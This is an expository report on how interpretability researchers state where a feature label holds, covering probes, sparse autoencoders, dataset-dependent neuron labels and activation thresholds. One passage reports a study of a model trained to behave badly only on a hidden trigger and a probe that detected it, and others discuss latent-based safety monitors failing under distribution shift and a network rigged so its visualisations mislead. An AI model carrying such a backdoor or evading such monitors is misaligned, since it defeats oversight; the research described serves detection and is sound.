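# How interpretability researchers state the domain in which a neural network's feature or concept holds

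## What is claimed when a feature is given a name

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks, the systems behind today's language and image models. Engineers choose how a network learns but don't specify what it learns, so researchers examine the trained network and try to work out what its parts do. When a part seems to respond to something recognisable, they give it a name, such as "the song-title neuron", "the Arabic feature" or "the truth direction". The name is an empirical claim based on particular experiments, inputs and strengths of response. The *domain* of the claim is the set of inputs, response strengths and other conditions under which its author says it holds, which may differ from the conditions the author tested.

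### Activations, units and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer takes this list as input and adds its result to it. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. An *activation* is the number that some part of the network takes on a given input. It changes from one input to the next, unlike the network's weights, which are fixed after training.

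A *unit* is whatever part of the network a researcher sets out to interpret. The simplest is a neuron, a single number inside a layer. Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this polysemanticity. It makes neurons hard to interpret, so researchers turned to directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. If *h* is the list of activations and *φ* a list of weights of the same length, the direction's activation is the sum of their products, *φ·h*. A neuron is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. A *latent* belongs to a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers attach to the model. An attention head is a larger component that computes, for each token, weights on other tokens and uses them to move information between positions.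 One number does not describe a head, so researchers usually report where it attends and what it adds to the residual stream.

In this report, a *feature* is a property of the model's internal representation that a unit may capture, a *concept* is the human idea that a researcher says the feature stands for, and a *label* is the wording. The literature uses "feature" much more loosely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considered three working definitions, leaned towards "properties of the input" that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and warned against settling on any of them too early. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input that a layer encodes, with an activation that measures how strongly the pattern is present. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count any subspace of the representation as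 a feature, whether or not it is meaningful. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict the concept and have a causal bearing on it, so calling something a feature in their sense already claims most of what a researcher would have to prove.

### The tools

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few latents chosen from a large dictionary. Its encoder *E* turns the activations *h* into a much longer list *z*, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder *D* multiplies each remaining entry by a direction that belongs to that latent and adds up the results. Training in the standard version minimises, on average over a large body of text,

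$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1, \qquad z = E(h).$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second is the total size of the entries of *z*, multiplied by a constant *λ*, and it keeps most of them at zero. Researchers hope that each latent will then represent one concept, but neither term refers to a concept. The label is added afterwards, usually by another language model that reads passages on which the latent was active and writes a description. Labelling by hand is impractical at this scale. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) attempts to reproduce an Anthropic study whose largest SAE had about 34 million latents.

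To train a probe, a researcher starts with a concept and collects inputs with known labels, such as true and false statements. The researcher then trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from the model's activations. If the probe is linear, its weights define a direction in activation space. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information needed to predict the labels, but the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

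Steering changes the activations while the model runs. The researcher picks a direction *v*, often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of examples, and adds *αv* to the activation *h*, where *α* sets the strength. With an SAE, the researcher can instead hold a latent at a chosen value. In the Anthropic study, as Ronge and colleagues recount it, the researchers held a latent labelled "transit infrastructure" at five times its maximum activation. The model, which had advised walking to a grocery store down the street, then advised walking across the bridge to get there.

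Ablation and patching replace an activation rather than add to it. In ablation the replacement is a constant, usually zero or the unit's average; in patching it is the activation that the unit had on a different input. (Causal abstraction, a formal way of matching a network to a simple causal model, relies on patching.) The researcher then compares some measure *M* of the output, such as the score of the correct answer, before and after:

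effect on input *x* = *M*(normal run on *x*) − *M*(run on *x* with the activation replaced).

### Several claims in one label

According to Barez and colleagues, a researcher would be justified in saying that a neuron represents "blue" if three conditions hold. The neuron's activation is large whenever the current word is "blue", it is close to zero otherwise, and the model uses the neuron, so that changing its activation pushes the output towards or away from blue-related content. Each condition can hold when the other two do not.

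Not every definition includes all of these conditions. Ronge and colleagues use a definition from Freiesleben (2026) as a working hypothesis. It has two conditions: the model part is active on instances of the concept, and manipulating it changes the role of the concept in the prediction. Read literally, the first condition allows a part that is active on every input, so the definition also needs to require that the part be inactive when the concept is absent.

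Researchers normally label SAE latents from their activations over samples of text, which do not by themselves show whether a latent influences the output. According to Joshi and colleagues, a good automatic description predicts when the latent will be active on new text but leaves its causal role open. Probes also leave open whether the network uses what they decode. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws a parallel with neuroscience, where experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from large parts of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise the object.

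Interventions provide evidence about whether a network uses a feature, but both an effect and the lack of one can mislead. A steering direction may mix several concepts, so a change in the output does not show that the direction normally tracks the concept in its label. An ablation that has no effect does not show that the unit was unused, because later components can partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues cite a case in zebra finches, where briefly silencing a brain region disrupts the bird's song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. They conclude that an effect shows that a component is causally relevant but does not establish what the component does.

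### Precision and recall

For the claims about presence and absence there are standard measures. Treat the unit as a detector that is either active or not, and compare it with the truth about each input. A hit is an input on which the unit is active and the concept is present; a false alarm is an input on which it is active and the concept is absent; a miss is an input on which the concept is present and the unit is inactive. Then

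$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}.$$

Interpretability papers often call precision "specificity" and recall "sensitivity". Using "specificity" for precision can cause confusion, because in statistics it means the share of concept-free inputs on which a detector does not fire. Barez and colleagues use the word for a third quantity, the share of an intervention's measured effects that falls on the target behaviour.

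*SynthSAEBench* (2026) scores latents this way, counting a latent as active whenever its value is above zero. Its data are synthetic, so the presence of each of its 16,384 features is known exactly. On real text, a person or another model has to judge whether the concept is present.

A feature's label can have high precision but low recall. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) sampled 10,000 latents and found 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a description fitted their activations well. Of these, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The paper measured sensitivity on generated text that resembled the passages that activated each latent, so the figures do not give recall over every form in which a concept can occur. Still, someone who relied on one of those 82 labels would expect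 the latent to be active on many passages where it is not.

Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test data. Suppose a latent labelled "drug dosage" is tested on 2.25 million tokens of English web text, of which 2,250 are part of a dose. The latent is active on 1,500 tokens, and 1,350 of those are part of a dose, so precision is 1,350/1,500, or 90%, and recall is 1,350/2,250, or 60%. Now suppose the latent is tested on the same amount of text from a source in which doses are ten times rarer, with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms on other tokens. It produces 135 hits and still about 150 false alarms, so precision drops to 47%. The network is the same in both tests, and precision drops because of a change in the *input distribution*, the population of texts or images from which the test inputs come, together with how often each sort occurs.

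### What a full statement has to fix

The list that follows is a summary for the reader and not a standard of the field. To say where a claim about a feature holds, one has to fix five things:

1. The unit, in a named model. For a latent this includes the layer and the particular SAE, since individual latents may not reappear when someone trains the SAE again. It includes the version of the model too: Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation validated at one point in training may not apply at another.
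2. The concept, drawn sharply enough that two people would sort the same inputs in the same way.
3. The input distribution.
4. The range of activations. A label that fits the strongest responses may not fit the weak ones, and holding a latent at five times its maximum tests a value that it did not reach on the sampled text.
5. The kind of evidence, with the error rate that the author tolerates.

Published advice overlaps with this list. The evaluation protocol of Barez and colleagues begins with "Define scope", in which the researcher names the model, the layers and the behaviour and sets up tests with clear criteria for success. It does not cover how strongly the unit must be active. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the rival explanations that their evidence cannot tell apart, which is a more demanding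 version of the fifth item.

In the invented case the bare label is "the drug-dosage feature". A full statement could run as follows:

> Latent 20,481 of one SAE, trained on layer 12 of model M, marks tokens in doses of medicine for people, such as "400 mg twice daily", but not amounts in recipes or laboratory protocols. The claim covers activations above 6 (the sample maximum was 31) on English web pages in which about one token in a thousand is part of such a dose. On 2.25 million tokens, with two annotators judging, the latent had 90% precision and 60% recall. Setting it to zero lowered the probability of the correct next token in 140 of 200 prompts that ended mid-dose. One false positive in ten activations is acceptable, and the claim does not cover doses the latent misses.

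This wording is too clumsy for a chart, but it makes clear what the label leaves open. For instance, the latent was not tested on doses written in Spanish, and the claim does not cover a faint mention at activation 2. The wording also shows that the precision figure comes from a broad sample of web pages, while the evidence that the model uses the latent comes from 200 prompts of a single type.

### Use on untested inputs

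Researchers usually want a label so that they can predict what the model will do next or monitor it in service, and both uses apply the label to inputs on which nobody tested it. The difference between the tested inputs and the new ones is a *distribution shift*. If a monitor relied on the invented latent, nine in ten of its alarms would be correct on the web pages of the original test, but more than half would be wrong on the text where doses are rarer. Barez and colleagues describe monitors of this general design, which would halt a model's answer when latents for explosives start to feed into it, and they list false positives from legitimate reasoning among the unsolved problems. They also list safety guarantees that must hold beyond the evaluated input distribution among the purposes that most require looking inside a model, although a label has the least direct support beyond that distribution.

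Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work that supports this worry. In that work, probes failed under distribution shift, and edits to a model's stored facts reverted when the question was paraphrased. A feature's label can also depend on the sample. For example, the description of one neuron in the language model BERT changes with the dataset.

A claim can also hold well beyond the inputs it was based on. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Barez and colleagues report, studied a model trained to behave badly only when a hidden trigger appeared. They built a detector from general questions about whether the model was doing something dangerous, with no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. They suggested that the activations for the two kinds of input lay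 so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The detector's success is therefore little evidence of whether its direction represents danger, deceit or just the presence of the trigger.

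## How the choice of texts or images changes the label

### Reading the top examples

To label a unit, a researcher usually runs a dataset through the model, sorts the inputs by how strongly they activate the unit, and names what the top ten or so have in common. For SAE latents, a language model usually does the labeling, and it may be given more than the top inputs. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the language model gets ten random passages that activate the latent and ten that do not, and names what the activating passages share.

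All these methods can only return inputs that are in the dataset. Suppose a unit responds to both song titles and dates, and the dataset consists of questions that people typed into a website. If many of the questions mention songs and few contain a date, the top ten will be about songs, and a reader will have no reason to suspect that the unit also responds to dates. The inputs at the top of the list also have more in common than the rest. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), a human judge had to spot the passage that did not activate a latent among passages that did. Accuracy averaged 65% over 56 latents, and 78% when the activating passages came from the strongest tenth.

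### One neuron, four corpora

The best-known demonstration of the problem is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021). The version of BERT they used represents each token as 768 numbers. BERT adds a special token to every sentence, and the researchers used the final layer's numbers for that token to represent the whole sentence, which is a common practice. A neuron in this study is one of the 768 positions, so it has one activation per sentence rather than one per word.

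The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the model: questions from the website Quora (164,246), Wikipedia passages collected for a question-answering task (58,645), a random sample of Wikipedia (203,736) and online novels (198,085).

Neuron 221's top sentences followed a different pattern in each dataset, and any one set would support a confident label. On Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, they opened with a date and reported an event, such as talks over a new stadium for Everton. In the novels, they described somebody taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

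A broader label that covers all three would need a test on new sentences if someone found it by looking at the nine printed in the paper. For instance, each of those nine contains the name of a person, a band or a club, but names are common in all of these corpora.

To see how general the problem was, the researchers prepared three kinds of ten-sentence sets: the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighting of all 768 numbers), and sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not which kind of set it was.

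| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Annotators rarely found patterns in random sentences, so they were not just seeing patterns everywhere. But the top sentences for a random direction looked as meaningful to them as a neuron's, even though nobody has a reason to think that BERT uses such a direction. A clear pattern in a unit's top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the unit has a special role in the model.

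Across the four corpora, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. This is a rough estimate, because there were only five to eight neuron sets per corpus and the researchers decided by hand which descriptions meant the same thing. One direction could also show several patterns at once, so changing the corpus may not account for the full 2.5.

### Why the patterns change

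Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect to the corpora, to the way BERT arranges sentences, and to the annotators.

Each corpus covers a narrow slice of English, and the corpora lie far enough apart in BERT's 768-dimensional space that a simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which one a sentence came from. The sentences that activate a given direction most strongly therefore differ in kind between corpora, and so do the strengths of their activations. When the ten highest activations for each neuron were compared between pairs of corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. A label based on the corpus with weaker activations then describes responses that are only moderate for that neuron.

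BERT also places similar sentences close together, which the researchers call local semantic coherence. If one question about a lyric activates a neuron strongly, its neighbours probably do too. The ten sentences that activate the neuron most can therefore be lyric questions even if the neuron has no particular connection with songs.

To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from each top sentence to its nearest neighbours in the full space. They scored the overlap between the two sets of distances from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). Sets of sentences with a pattern averaged 0.026, and those without one averaged 0.010. The difference is statistically significant across all corpora combined (p = 0.0004), but not for either Wikipedia corpus alone. Both scores are very low. The test supports the explanation but doesn't show that it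 accounts for most of the effect.

A few unusual sentences also took up a large share of the top places. On Quora, the 1% of questions furthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places across all 768 neurons. A question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and a request for songs similar to a Noel Gallagher track for 40. A song-related label on this corpus may therefore reflect which questions are unusual more than anything particular to the neuron. Outliers don't fully explain the effect, which remained when the researchers removed the most distant 1% and then 10% of sentences.

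The annotators contributed as well. One of the six recorded 0.56 patterns per direction and another recorded 1.6.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model might represent a concept. A *global concept* has a direction along which sentences with the concept become more and more common, whatever the starting point. A *dataset-level concept* also has a direction, but it is meaningful only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie. A *local concept* is a cluster of sentences with no such direction, and the ten sentences that most activate a neuron may happen to fall inside that cluster.

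The researchers looked for global and dataset-level concepts by counting words, which let them use the full range of activations instead of only the top ten. They took the 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in every corpus. For each neuron, they divided a corpus into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a token became steadily more or less common from the lowest group to the highest.

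| Corpora in which the trend had to be steady | Share of neuron–token pairs | Share with the same direction in each | Chance rate for random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22.7–29.6% | – | 1.7% |
| Two | 7.4–10.9% | 5.9–10.7% | 0.03% |
| Three | 3.0–4.2% | 2.4–3.7% | 0.0005% |
| All four | 1.9% | 1.6% | under 0.00001% |

The paper gives a chance rate only for a single corpus. Five groups can come in 120 orders, two of which are steady, so that rate is 2/120, or 1.7%. For four independent corpora, the chance rate is 1.7% to the fourth power, or about one in 13 million. This second rate is the one to compare with the 1.9% for all four corpora, so the closeness of 1.9% to 1.7% does not suggest that the result is noise.

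A stricter baseline than random order assumes that steady trends are as common in each corpus as the researchers found, but that a trend in one corpus is unrelated to trends in the others. Multiplying the four single-corpus rates then gives 0.5% of pairs with a steady trend in all four corpora, and about 0.06% with a steady trend in the same direction in all four. The observed rates are well above these, at 1.9% and 1.6%, so some directions in BERT seem to carry over between corpora.

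However, only 6–8% of the pairs with a steady trend in a given corpus had one in all four. The tokens that carried over most often were mostly grammatical words, such as "can" (120 neurons) and "is" (99), although "god" (76) was among them. Word counts are also a rough stand-in for concepts, so the method would miss a global concept that novelists and Wikipedia editors express in different words.

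### The same problem with images

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran a similar comparison on a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used NetDissect, which gives a neuron the label of the human-named image regions that best match its activity. They labelled 123 neurons twice, once with the ADE20k image collection and once with Pascal, and 60 got very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

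The researchers found that when a neuron's two labels disagreed, as neuron 239's did, the label from one collection usually scored below the method's threshold on the other. This suggests that most of these neurons don't respond to both concepts. The researchers suspect that the labels differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

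Researchers can avoid choosing a dataset by generating an input instead. In *feature visualisation*, a program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise a unit's activation. The resulting picture is supposed to show what the unit detects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network processes such pictures the way it processes photographs.

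One study examined visualisations, which are images optimised to activate a particular unit, for the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier in which each last-layer unit stands for a known class. It compared the activations that visualisations and photographs produced in earlier layers, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0. In those layers, the activations for an image optimised for the cat unit were about as similar to those for a cat photograph as the activations for a pizza photograph would be. Similarity rose only in the last third.

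This removes the reason for assuming that a label from a visualisation also covers photographs, though the label may still be right, since an unusual picture can reach the right unit by an unusual route. Geirhos and colleagues rigged a network so that a unit responds to feathers in photographs while its visualisation shows a donut. They did this by adding a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from visualisations. When they applied the same method to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

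Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. Suppose a researcher knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them. If the unit could be any function that a neural network can compute, no method of predicting its activation on new inputs from this information can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint between those two activations. A list of top-activating sentences gives the same kind of information, but only for the sentences in one dataset. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, which is sensible advice for these lists too.

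### Newer models and SAE latents

The networks in these studies date from 2018 or earlier, and much current work labels SAE latents instead of neurons. One part of the BERT result also holds for SAEs, since units with random components still produce readable patterns. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some components fixed at or held near random values. In one version, random weights determined which inputs excited each latent, and training could adjust only the threshold and what the latent added to the output. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

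Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on randomly weighted versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. In many settings the latents' descriptions scored about as well as those from the trained model, although the gap was wider for the smallest models. Latents from the random models tended to be active on only one or a few tokens, while those from the trained model became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A label such as "the word 'bank'" is therefore weaker evidence that the model has learned something than a label that covers many words.

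There is less evidence on whether a latent's label changes with the corpus. None of these newer studies labels the same latents from scratch on several corpora, so there is no rate to compare with the 60 in 123 for image neurons, but there are individual cases. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a latent that separated Italian items from others almost perfectly on one dataset, with a score of 0.989 where guessing gives 0.5. Its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Either label might fit the latent better outside that dataset. The paper chose this latent from a very large dictionary because it did best on the Italian task, and found that some latents chosen this way had no evident connection with the task's subject.

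Jiang and colleagues used an SAE trained on chat conversations, with 61,521 ready-made labels, to find differences between other sets of texts. When they compared the outputs of different language models, they relabelled the 200 latents that differed most, to reduce the number of bad labels. In an earlier test, they compared ordinary answers with answers in an organised tone, and one of the latents that stood out was labelled "Q/A transition points in educational content". The label is related to the change in tone, but a reader who took it literally would wrongly conclude that the answers had become educational content.

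To rely less on a corpus, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, put every token in the model's vocabulary into a very short text and recorded which ones activated a latent. This reaches words that a corpus may lack, but it leaves out longer contexts. For 100 latents of Gemma-2-2B, they tested the labels on new prompts, some of which should activate the latent and some of which should not. Labels from this probing scored 72.7 out of 100, and labels from stored corpus examples scored 82.1. An automated agent then ran further tests, which exposed errors in both sets of labels, and its revisions raised the scores to 88.5 and 91.4 respectively.

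### How many datasets are enough

Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to use several datasets. The advice is sound, but it doesn't specify how many to use or what to do when different datasets give different labels.

For the number of inputs *within* a dataset, there is a mathematical answer. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat labelling as a search through a list *C* of candidate concepts for the one that best matches the unit. For several common measures of match, they show that with probability at least 1 − *δ* every candidate's measured score lies within *r* of its true score, where

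$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For accuracy, *n* is the total number of inputs; for precision, it is the number on which the unit is active; and for recall, it is the number that contain the concept. With 1,000 candidates, a 5% risk of error and a margin of 0.05, *n* must be about 2,100. Measuring recall for a concept that occurs in one input in a thousand would therefore take about 2.1 million inputs. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer may be enough in practice, but ten top examples are far too few.

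The formula assumes that the inputs are independent draws from the population to which the label will apply. A million more Quora questions would make the song label for neuron 221 more certain for Quora, but no more certain for novels. A method that Yan and colleagues propose for checking whether a label is stable has the same limit. It draws many new datasets at random from the original one, repeats the labelling on each, and reports the set of concepts that come up most often. This shows how much a label depends on which images happened to be drawn, but not how it would change with images from another source, because every new dataset contains only images from the original.

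No such formula exists for the number of *datasets*. The word counts from BERT suggest that four were too few. The average share of steady trends fell from 27% in one corpus to 9% in two, 4% in three and 1.9% in four. Adding the fourth corpus still roughly halved the share, and a fifth would probably have lowered it further. The mixture of datasets matters too. The two corpora that agreed most often (10.9%) both came from Wikipedia, so the study had fewer than four independent sources.

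It may be better to choose datasets for the explanations they can rule out. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite the BERT study as a warning about explanations that researchers check only on the kind of data that produced them. They recommend controlled shifts, which keep the supposed mechanism in place and break the alternatives. On Quora, for example, neuron 221 might respond to song titles or to questions like "What is the meaning of…?" If the two usually occur together, more Quora questions would not show which one matters, but a few hundred statements that mention songs, along with questions about the meaning of other things, could.

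Ramaswamy and colleagues instead recommend using data that resemble what the network was trained on. This suits a researcher who wants to know what a neuron learned to do in training, but it is less helpful to someone who plans to use the label in a monitor, where inputs may differ from the training data. Their finding implies that anyone building such a monitor should test the label on a sample of data from the place where it will run.

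When the labels still disagree after such tests, the claims limited to one corpus may be true. "On Quora questions, the sentences that most excite neuron 221 ask about the meaning of songs" accurately describes the top examples, even though the novels contradict the broader claim "neuron 221 is the song-title neuron", which names no corpus.

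## How strongly the feature must be active

The ten sentences that most strongly activate a unit come from one dataset and from the high end of the unit's activation range. A researcher who labels the unit from passages that activated it at levels between 25 and 31 has not seen the passages that activate it at 2, so the label may fit only the strong activations.

Simple geometry can produce this result. Suppose a model represents songs and legal contracts as two perpendicular directions, and a latent's direction lies 15 degrees from "songs", tilted towards "contracts". Its activation is 0.97 (cos 15°) times the songs value plus 0.26 (sin 15°) times the contracts value. A passage with a songs value of 20 activates the latent at 19.3, and one with a contracts value of 20 activates it at 5.2. The top examples will all be about songs, but examples with activations around 5 will include both passages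 that barely mention a song and passages entirely about contracts.

### Sampling across the range

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) suggest that a slight misalignment of this kind may be one reason their labels fitted weak activations less well than strong ones. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and focused on one SAE with 4,096 latents. They think earlier work, including their own, paid too much attention to the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, which can make a neuron that responds to several concepts look as if it responds to one.

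To avoid this, they divided the range between zero and each unit's maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. A blinded annotator, who was also one of the authors, scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. Scores went up to 14 and reflected the annotator's confidence in the interpretation, its specificity, and how well it fitted both the active tokens and the tokens that the unit made more likely. The median latent interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not even form a hypothesis about it.

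Equal intervals make weak activations visible, but they don't show how often a label is right overall. Suppose a label is correct for 25% of tokens in the lowest interval and 98% in each of the other ten. The unweighted average is 91%. But if 60% of the active tokens fall in the lowest interval, the latent's precision is only 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 98%, or 54%. To estimate precision, a researcher has to weight each interval by the number of tokens in it.

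Some scores are designed to give more weight to strong activations. In a set of SAE evaluations on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers and updates, one measure weights each example by its activation as a fraction of the latent's maximum. This suits a researcher who cares mostly about strong activations, but a label can score high even if it is usually wrong for weak ones.

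### A computable test for Arabic script

Measuring precision at each activation level requires deciding, for a very large number of tokens, whether the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues made this easy by choosing concepts that a program can recognise from the characters alone, such as Arabic script, Hebrew script and DNA sequences. They say they picked these latents because they were easier to analyse.

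For Arabic script, the program gives a string *s* the score

$$\log\frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log\frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}.$$

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. The researchers set P(Arabic | *s*) to 1 if every character in the string belongs to an Arabic block of Unicode, the standard list of characters, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. If P(Arabic) is about 0.0013, the score (in natural logarithms) is roughly 6.6 in the first case and −16.4 in the second, so it works almost as a yes-or-no test. The model's tokeniser sometimes splits an Arabic character into two tokens. For such a fragment, they used the share of its occurrences that belong to Arabic script. Because earlier tokens can influence an activation, they gave each token the highest score among the strings that end with it.

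Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5. Although 25% is low for a latent labeled as Arabic script, it is about 190 times the base rate, so even the weakest activations are evidence of Arabic script.

Some of the apparent errors may come from the program, which counts punctuation as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. With the DNA latent, nearly all the disagreements the researchers inspected were DNA sequences that the program had missed, for instance because they contained a space.

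Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most because they have larger effects on the output. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the scores of possible next tokens is roughly proportional to its activation. They acknowledge that for larger models the argument relies on conjecture. They also set the Arabic latent to zero in examples at two levels of activation, one about half the other. This made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens at both levels, and more so at the higher one.

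### When the concept becomes rarer

The importance of weak activations also depends on how common the concept is in the data where someone uses the label. As with the invented drug-dosage latent, precision drops as the concept becomes rarer. If a latent is active on 90% of tokens with the concept and 0.1% of the others, its precision is 90% when 1% of tokens have the concept and 47% when 0.1% do. When 0.01% do, a million tokens produce 90 correct activations and about 1,000 false ones, so precision is 8%.

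If *r* is the share of concept tokens on which the latent is active, *f* the share of other tokens on which it is active, and *p* the share of all tokens that carry the concept, then

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{r}{f}\times\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Ignoring weak activations usually lowers *f* proportionally more than *r*, which raises the ratio of *r* to *f*. From the figures for the Arabic latent, we can calculate this ratio at each level of activation, and then the precision on text where Arabic script is more or less common. The middle column of the table shows measured values. The outer columns show calculated values, which assume that the latent's responses to Arabic text and to other text don't depend on where the text comes from.

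| Activation of the Arabic latent | Arabic is 1.3% of tokens | 0.13% (measured) | 0.013% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely active | 77% | 25% | 3% |
| Any activation above zero | 98% | 81% | 30% |
| Above 5 | 99.8% | 98% | 83% |

If the text contained a tenth as much Arabic, the label "active on Arabic script" would be wrong for most of the feature's activations, but it would still be right for about five in six activations above 5. A label that states a threshold therefore stays more accurate under this kind of distribution shift.

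### Rating examples with a language model

No simple program can recognise discussions of neuroscience. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, therefore used a language model as the judge. This is the Anthropic study that Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce, and it examined Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model at the time. The researchers tested four latents, which they had again chosen for their straightforward interpretations:

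- the Golden Gate Bridge
- brain sciences
- monuments and popular tourist attractions
- transit infrastructure.

For each latent, they took about 1,000 activations from the data used to train the SAE and asked Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, to rate how well the label fitted the text:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or relates to text far from the active token |
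| 2 | It is loosely related to the active text, or relates to text near it |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the active text |

The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. For all four latents, text that strongly activated the latent fitted its label very well, and the fit worsened as activation weakened. The bridge latent was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. Text that weakly activated the transit latent included mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

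To calculate precision from these ratings, a researcher would have to decide whether a rating of 2 counts as the concept being present, and that decision could change the result a great deal for weak activations. Precision also depends on how the concept is described. A passage about another San Francisco landmark is a false positive if the description is "the Golden Gate Bridge", but not if it is "San Francisco landmarks".

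Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weaker fit. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The SAE might have separated features imperfectly, or features whose directions are not quite perpendicular might interfere with each other inside the model. The label might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. If activation strength represents confidence, the label is right and a user only needs to set a threshold, but if the label is slightly wrong, a threshold hides the mistake. Researchers cannot use the ratings to tell which explanation is right, because all of them predict a worse fit at low activations.

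The researchers were not very worried about the weakest activations because they had found that rounding small activations down to zero could improve precision without making the SAE's reconstructions much worse. This is a good reason to discard weak activations when describing what a latent mostly does, but it doesn't help someone whose monitor raises an alarm at any activation above zero.

### Labelling ranges instead of neurons

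Instead of ignoring the lower part of the range, a researcher could give it a label of its own. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose that the basic thing to interpret is a range of a neuron's activations and not the neuron as a whole. They recorded neurons in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B while the models classified texts, and treated each class, such as a news topic, as a concept. A neuron's activations for one class usually formed something close to a bell curve, and among the neurons with the highest activations the curves for different classes often had different centres. The researchers assigned to each concept the range

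$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma],$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of the neuron's activations on texts with that concept. For a true bell curve this covers about 98.8% of them.

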